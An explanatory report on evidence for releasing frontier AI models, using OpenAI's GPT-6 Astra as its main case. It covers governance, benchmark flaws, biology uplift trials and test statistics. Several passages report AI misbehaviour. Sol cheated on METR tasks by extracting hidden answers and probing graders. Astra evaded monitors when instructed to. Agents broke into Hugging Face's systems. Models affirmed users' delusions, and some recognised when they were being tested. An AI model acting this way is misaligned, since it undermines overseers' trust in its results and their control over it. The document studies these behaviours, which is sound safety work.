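# Evidence for releasing frontier AI models and documenting their evaluation

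## What a release decision is and which documents record it

A release decision is a company's choice about whether to make an AI model it has trained available, to whom and under what conditions. For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the decision is partly a judgement about safety. A model that writes good software may also help someone break into a hospital's network, or may take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The company has to judge these risks before the public has used the model, and it relies heavily on its own tests.

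*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most risk management standards for AI predate frontier models and address narrow systems. These standards give limited help to frontier developers. The maker of a narrow system can say what it is for, but the developer of a frontier model also has to consider uses it never intended, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

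One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI published a long report on the day of the launch, and also published an account of the weeks before it.

### Terms

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. OpenAI encrypted its checkpoints and tightened access to them during Astra's development, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

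A model version is one fixed set of weights and settings, and one product name can cover several versions. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Two published scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol", Astra's predecessor, may therefore come from different versions.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a smile detector made by fine-tuning a face-recognition network.

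A model's harness is the software around it, made up of prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Alongside Astra, OpenAI updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, and gave a single figure, 1.9 times faster, for the combined effect of the new harness and model. Readers cannot tell from that figure how much of the speedup came from the model.

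An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. ExploitBench, for instance, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.

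A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, a filter, or a rule about who gets access. Astra's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller programs that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised.

### A release in order

The stages of a release are training, tests on checkpoints, use inside the company, final tests, an internal review, the release decision, launch and monitoring. They overlap considerably. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into just three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each.

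Testing starts before training ends. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI picks a checkpoint to assess during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before anyone outside the company has access. In early August 2026, internal tests of Astra showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity, and OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The announcement had consequences well before launch because a model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development, whereas one at the High level needs them only before deployment.

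OpenAI was already tightening its controls. Earlier that summer, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's, and a longer hold on larger runs for future versions. OpenAI restarted the largest of these runs on August 28. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the new monitoring at about 20% of computing overhead.

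Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, comes next. Even before release, a model that can break into protected systems is a hazard on its developer's own network. OpenAI therefore required Astra to pass a set of alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model stays within its instructions and limits) before staff could use it. The company kept access narrow at first, then offered the model more broadly to staff as a coding agent. Monitors covered all work in which the model used tools, and they paged people who could stop it.

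The framework has two kinds of final test. Automated evaluations have scores set in advance, and a model that reaches one may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI relies on automation because it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing has to keep pace. OpenAI used both kinds of test for Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench but might have seen some of that material in training, so OpenAI built a second test set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra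 had reached the Critical threshold.

An internal review follows, based on two documents that the public does not see in full. The Capabilities Report gives the test results and anything that affects their interpretation. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur and the measures against each, gives evidence that those measures work, and assesses the residual risk (the risk that remains with them in place).

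A release decision usually comes with conditions. On September 1 OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release but reserved its most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports this restriction. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

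The company continues to monitor real use after launch. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before continuing; in the API, the task stops. Under the framework, if there is reasonable evidence that a safeguard is failing, the company reassesses whether its safeguards are sufficient.

### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

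At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation. This group of senior staff from across the company reads the two reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of release. It also considers what models from other companies already make possible, so its judgement is partly about how much risk a release would add.

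Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to go ahead with a release and accepts any residual risk. The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors oversees the process. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

Formally, the group is only advisory. Leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without its participation; OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". This has advantages, since one identifiable person is answerable for the outcome and the company has to document the group's decision and reasoning, of which employees can request a summary. But the group's members depend on leadership for their seats, and only the board can overrule leadership. How much the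 arrangement restrains anyone depends on how closely the board examines leadership's decisions, which the framework leaves largely to the board.

The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team and moved senior members elsewhere. OpenAI denied this. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the company's reply that research leaders for each of the three fields report to the head of safety. In both accounts specialists handle each field, but the accounts differ on whether a central team still exists.

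The rules were changing as well. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to revise the text before any of its models reached Critical, and committed to halting development of any such model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. By mid-August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient "under our Preparedness Framework". The pauses and the new training requirements may well satisfy the 2025 rule, but OpenAI gives no version number in the announcement of that decision, and readers need to know which text applied to check the decision against it.

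### From the model card to the system card

The model card is the oldest of the public documents. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model, with nine headings including basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Above all, they called for developers to break results down by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups. The card for a smile detector showed that the false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong) was much higher for older men than for other groups, which is information that someone choosing a model could use.

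The model card proposal suits the kind of model it was written for. A smile detector, for example, has one job, so its developer can list the proper uses and warn against others. It gives one kind of answer, so testers can count its mistakes. The harm the card is meant to prevent comes mostly from those mistakes, when the system misjudges a person. With a frontier model, much of the worry is that correct and competent help to the wrong person may do the most damage, and a table of error rates is of little use in assessing that risk.

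Mitchell and colleagues recognized that models change, and they asked for an updated card with every release. The card for their other example, a classifier for abusive comments, covers two versions because version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and version 5 did much better. But such a classifier doesn't change between releases, and nobody adds a harness that gives it new abilities.

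They also intended the card to come after the decision, once a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks. The card therefore describes a model that has already been approved, and the argument for approving it lies elsewhere. They did not expect the format to prevent misleading claims. They wrote that a card's value depends on its author's integrity, and they recommended outside audits as well. Later evidence supports their caution. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating model cards automatically, cites an analysis of many cards in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues also find that adoption of model cards and system cards is uneven, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

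A system card, which covers more ground, is the public document that a developer issues with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Astra's card has sections on the model's use inside OpenAI, its resistance to manipulation and its alignment. It also includes unwelcome results. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, and it has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor had, which makes that reasoning a weaker basis for monitoring. OpenAI has kept adding to the card. It logged six changes in September alone, and the index at OpenAI's *Safety* lists an October 26 addendum for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

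### The other documents

A safety framework comes before any particular model and sets out which dangers a company will test for, where its thresholds lie and what it will do when a model crosses one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Such frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) responded with a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its internal practice.

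Three further documents serve narrower purposes. In a periodic risk report, a developer gives its view, at set intervals, of the risk from its models, whether or not it is launching anything. The Model Report is the safety and security report that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give to a regulator, the European AI Office. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

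| Document | Purpose | Main reader | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Set thresholds and promise responses | Public, regulators, staff | Before any particular model; revised from time to time |
| Capabilities and Safeguards Reports (OpenAI) | Inform the recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Before the decision |
| Safety case | Argue that a stated use is safe enough | Whoever must approve that use | Before approval; revised as evidence changes |
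| Model card | Describe a model, its uses and its errors | People choosing or using the model | With each release |
| System card | Report tests, risks and safeguards | Public, researchers, customers | At launch, with later corrections |
| Model Report | Account for systemic risk under the EU Code | European AI Office | Around entry to the EU market, with updates |
| Periodic risk report | Assess risk across a developer's models | Public, outside reviewers | At set intervals |

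Companies do not use these names consistently, and one document may combine two types. A document's purpose and timing are a safer guide to its type than its title.

Readers of any release document need to know what the evidence shows, whether others can check it, and how long it stays true. All three questions are hard to answer from Astra's card. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs and Astra in none, but on September 9 OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On September 22 it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, an evaluation on health questions, because it had misconfigured the original run. Readers could not have detected that error from the published score alone. By the end of the month, the card also had appendices for two more models and for an always-on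 agent that runs on Astra. Applying the September 3 results to any of these would require separate evidence.

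## Evidence about what a model can do

The simplest safety argument for a release is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A model that cannot help an untrained person make a pathogen needs no special safeguard against that use. The usual evidence for this is a low score on a test.

A low score shows only how one version of a model did on one set of tasks, with one harness and one set of instructions. To conclude that the model lacks an ability, a developer also needs four things to be true. The test has to measure the ability that matters. The testers have to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. The version they tested has to match the one the company releases, and the result has to be precise enough to rule out a worrying level of ability. If any of these is false, the conclusion may be wrong even if the score is accurate.

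The developer also needs to say before testing which score would count as reassuring. Otherwise, it can call a score of 40% low or high after seeing it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three ways to assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities. A developer can show that a new model scores consistently below an older one that it already considers safe. It can test for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or it can simulate a large part of the threat from end to end, with and without the model, and measure the difference. Comparing the model with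 an older one is quick, but it relies on the earlier judgement being correct. A simulation requires fewer assumptions about which skill is the bottleneck, but takes far more time and people.

### Flawed tests

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from a real open-source project. The model gets a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, and writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. The scores also mattered for safety, because OpenAI tracks and forecasts coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has listed a hard subset of the problems among the autonomy evaluations in a system card.

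OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explains its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the 138, the tests demanded details that a correct solution need not have. One problem's tests required a function name that the description never gave, so good fixes that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

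The 59.4% fault rate applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them. But that is still 82 faulty problems out of 500, which might limit a flawless programmer to a score of about 84%. The best model score at the time was 80.9%. Faults of this kind make a model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous when the score is used to claim that the model can't do something.

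The benchmark had another defect, which pushed scores up: its problems and solutions are public, and models had seen some of them in training. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies, all of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of certain problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix when given only a problem's identifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. Nobody knows how much either defect changes a given model's score, so the two cannot be assumed to cancel out.

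OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete fixes. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks, passed through weak tests, lucky guesses or memorization. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories, according to The Decoder's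 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Exam questions and laboratory work

A test can be free of errors and still measure the wrong thing. In early 2025 o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the fear about biological weapons is that a model could help someone carry out the laboratory work, and good answers to experts' questions may not help that person much.

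Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in a randomised controlled trial. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them AI models as well as the internet and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the building of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers registered the trial's design and main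 outcome before it began.

That outcome was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI achieved it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain a gap of that size. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

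Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. This study was smaller, with 57 participants, and only ten of them did the written and multiple-choice tasks. Both studies used models from the same few months of 2025, so the models' age does not explain the difference.

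*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined participants' conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial and found that some participants failed because their materials and method could not have worked together. Many people instead attribute the lack of uplift to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only with practice. That explanation fits the fact that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the cloning task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the rest had failed at the manual work. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

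Many of the others had therefore failed at a step done entirely on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If they are right, part of what looked like a lasting barrier was a weakness of one generation of models, and a developer should be wary of citing the trial in support of a newer model.

### Elicitation

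Testers can also miss some of what a model knows. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked which experiment should come next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they had not used. The 40.8% score may be a fair measure of an agent working alone, but it understates what someone with a little expertise could get from it.

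The same objection applies to trials with human participants. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But participants who used the models heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used them little. Participants may have lacked skill at questioning the models, which real attackers could have or acquire.

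Refusals cause a simpler error, because a model that declines to answer may score zero even if it could answer correctly. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to report which safeguards were active and how the testers adapted to them. To find a model's limits, testers need a version that does not refuse, along with the tools and number of attempts that a determined user would have. They can never prove that they found the best method, and a model may also detect the test and perform below its ability. But they can report how much effort they made, so that readers can compare it with the effort an attacker could make.

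### The version behind the score

A safeguard can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at developing cyber exploits. Claude Fable 5, which the same system card covers, scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers recognise cybersecurity work and pass it to Opus 4.8. The low score is a fairly good guide to what customers will get while the classifiers work, but it doesn't measure what Fable 5 could do if someone got past them.

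Participants in the laboratory trial could switch between models as they liked, and two newer ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available during the trial. The result therefore applies to that summer's models as a group. Developers cannot treat it as a measurement of a particular model, let alone of a successor.

### What counts as a success

Someone has to decide which attempts succeeded, even with the right test and the right version of the model. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks,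 which take people anywhere from minutes to a day.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests that would grade it. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
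|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The usual method counts an attempt that ended in cheating as a failure. This is lenient when the question is whether a model has become too capable, because it can understate what the model can do. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding a hidden answer also takes some skill. Discarding those attempts instead removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which made the resulting interval useless.

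METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That inference is reasonable, but it is not based on a low score on METR's own test.

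Corrections for unintended solutions can also be small. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, then blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Testers have to read the attempts to find out whether the correction is large or small.

### Precision

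Suppose a developer decides that a 35% success rate on some class of dangerous tasks would be concerning. Its model succeeds on 10 of 40 independent tasks, or 25%. How far might that be from the model's success rate over many more tasks of the same kind?

For a score of 25% on 40 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40), or about 0.068. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score gives a rough 95% interval from 12% to 38%. The score is ten points below the 35% threshold, but the test does not rule out a true rate that high. At the same success rate, the developer would need about 73 tasks to bring the top of the interval below 35%. Even a model that failed all 40 tasks could have a true success rate of about 7%.

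These figures assume that the tasks are independent, and often they are not. If the 40 tasks are eight problems in five variations each, a model that solves one variation will probably solve the others, so the 40 results contain less information than results from 40 unrelated tasks would. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance triples, so the 40 tasks are equivalent to about 13 independent ones and the interval runs from 2% to 48%. Running the same tasks ten times does not correct for this, because repetition shows how consistently the model handles those tasks, not how it would do on others.

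LabBench is a real example of such grouping. Its 20 tasks have 20 to 22 marking criteria each, or about 420 verdicts in all. If the verdicts were independent, the interval around Astra's 40.8% would extend less than five points either way. Reilly and colleagues report a wider interval of 34% to 48%, or about seven points either way.

Rare successes weakened the laboratory trial even more. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but both were around 6%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the main result runs from 0.25 to 2.6 times the internet group's success rate. The trial supports the conclusion that AI did not greatly change novices' chances of success in mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence that AI gave them no help.

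### When tests no longer rule anything out

All of this assumes that the model scores low, but models increasingly score high. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show differences between them or limits to what they can do. One of the laboratory trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), points out that until recently companies could help rule out biological risk by showing that models did worse than experts on benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks. As the trial suggests, a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, but it means that companies can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the knowledge.

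Developers can write harder tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. But models have beaten most earlier benchmarks within months, so developers cannot count on a new one staying difficult.

Developers rely on expert judgement for much of what tests can't settle. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which was already on general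 release, and said that Opus 5 was no more capable overall. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the logic of the comparison but complains that the autonomy tests are fully saturated and that Anthropic is going on "vibes". His complaint has force, because a chain of comparisons can be no more reliable than the judgement about the first model.

Expert predictions can also be measurably wrong. Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the expected advantage for AI did not appear. Afterwards, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Forecasters had also seen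 each other's estimates by then, so some of the agreement may be conformity. Still, the errors are a good reason to have experts write down their predictions before a study's results are released.

Human uplift studies, which compare people with and without a model, measure what experts are otherwise guessing at, but they are slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. The researcher writing for METR therefore proposes perhaps two large trials a year, each covering several models, with benchmarks in between. This works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after launch when a trial's results are worrying. A developer can do that for a model that runs on its own servers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.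 Trials with novices also don't show how much a model would help expert attackers, and studies of experts would be harder to design and staff.

### Tests of the safeguards

Once a developer concedes that a model might be dangerous, its case for release has to show that, because of the safeguards, people who try to misuse the model will fail, be caught or get too little to matter. This requires separate evidence, because a capability test run with safeguards on does not show how well they withstand someone trying to defeat them. Refusals on a fixed list of questions don't show this either, since attackers change their approach when one fails. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. These are the users' own impressions of mid-2025 models, but a developer should want to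 know whether its users would report the same.

A good report on a safeguard test starts by stating what the safeguard is meant to stop people from doing, and which people. It names the versions of the model and the safeguard, because a change to either can invalidate the result. It also states how many people attacked the safeguard, how skilled they were, how long they had, and what access and inside information the developer gave them. Readers can then judge whether a real attacker would be better equipped than the testers were.

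The results should include the number of attempts and successes, with a confidence interval for the success rate. If a team gets nothing past the safeguards in 40 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, and higher if the attempts were variations on one idea. The results should also include how useful any successful output was, ideally compared with what the same model provides with its safeguards off. This distinguishes a filter that lets through a few harmless fragments from one that occasionally fails completely.

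The report should also say how often the safeguard blocks legitimate work, since a company may loosen it later if customers complain. It should record how long the developer took to notice a successful attack and repair the weakness, and whether the testers tried again after the repair. A detailed account of a failure can help the next attacker, so the developer could treat sensitive details the way McCaslin and colleagues suggest for capability tests, by giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing that body's statement about them.

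A developer has to start building safeguards before it knows that it needs them. A researcher writing for METR notes that the classifiers that block requests about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will have no safeguard ready to test.

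## Evidence about how a model will behave

A model may be able to deceive its users or exceed its permissions but seldom do either. If a developer concedes that its model can do these things, the case for release depends partly on how the model behaves. Capability tests provide little evidence about this behavior. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) likewise defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities.

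In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested several models in long conversations with simulated users who made delusional claims. The models affirmed claims that they correctly criticised in isolation, so they would have done well on a test of whether they could recognise a delusion. Telling a model to be honest produced some pushback, but within a few turns it was affirming the claims again. Luthra ran most of the variations on a single model, so the pattern may not generalise.

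The claim that a model cannot do something also needs different evidence from the claim that it will not. Testers can support the first claim through elicitation, since a model that fails with the best tools and prompts available will presumably fail with worse ones. No single test condition can support the second claim in this way, because behaviour depends on the situation. A model that stays within its permissions in a tidy test may exceed them when a tool breaks six hours into a task. The developer needs to know how often the model misbehaves across the situations it will meet, and whether it nearly always misbehaves in particular situations. A single failure proves that the model can misbehave, but is little evidence of how often it will.

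### How many clean trials are enough

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

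Three hundred trials without a failure put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such trials, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular product, because a service with ten million conversations a day would produce a thousand failures a day.

Someone also has to grade 30,000 transcripts, and developers increasingly give this work to other models. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the transcripts will contain about three real failures. An AI judge that wrongly flags one clean transcript in 1,000 will add about 30 false alarms. If the judge misses half the real failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, gives an example from Anthropic's paper in which a judge may rate a response as safe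 because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Anthropic wants developers to check their AI judges against human experts.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often are not in behavioural or capability tests. If 300 trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and each scenario either always or never triggers the failure, the bound is about 10%. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, recommend estimating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and contexts. This works when some trials failed, but when none did, every resample is also free of failures, and the developer has to assume how closely related the runs are.

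Most trials are also unrepresentative of real use, and many behavioural tests are deliberately hard. When OpenAI published its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it warned readers not to treat the results as directly representative of real-world misbehaviour. Anthropic describes its simulations from summer 2026, which covered models from six companies, as an active search for misalignment under controlled conditions. A failure rate from such a search depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. A clean result on easy scenarios, on the other hand, may make a model look safer than it will be in use.

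### Single prompts and whole conversations

Many safety tests send the model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. In its paper published on November 13, 2026, Anthropic criticises both parts of this method. A refusal can be the wrong response. For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail to direct a person in crisis towards help. Anthropic therefore asks developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance.

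Testing with a single prompt is a problem because people can obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to Anthropic, a good answer to the first message does not guarantee a good one a few messages later. In one of the paper's examples, a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might seem harmless. Anthropic's remedy is to have a second model play the user and respond to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. How well this predicts real use depends on how closely the second model resembles a real user, and an unconvincing imitation may reveal that the conversation is a test.

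Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models with roughly 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 longer conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in conversations. The success rate against Anthropic's models rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. But attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded relatively often with single prompts and less often than on any other model in conversations, about 8% of the time. A single-prompt score therefore doesn't reliably give an upper or lower bound on failures in conversation.

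Turning on reasoning roughly halved the 88% attack success rate of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, so a claim about the model's behaviour means little without specifying whether reasoning was on. These rates were measured under attack, and ordinary users would see fewer failures.

### Evaluation awareness

Even realistic tasks give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Metagaming is a broader term for any reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen that goes beyond the scenario the task describes. OpenAI found that metagaming increased while it was training o3 and later models to be more capable, and that the increase extended to capability tests and games. A model can therefore become test-aware without being trained on safety tests.

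In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the awareness of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real conversations with its awareness in traditional tests and in a simulation built from real conversations.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
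| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests; none detected in capability tests |
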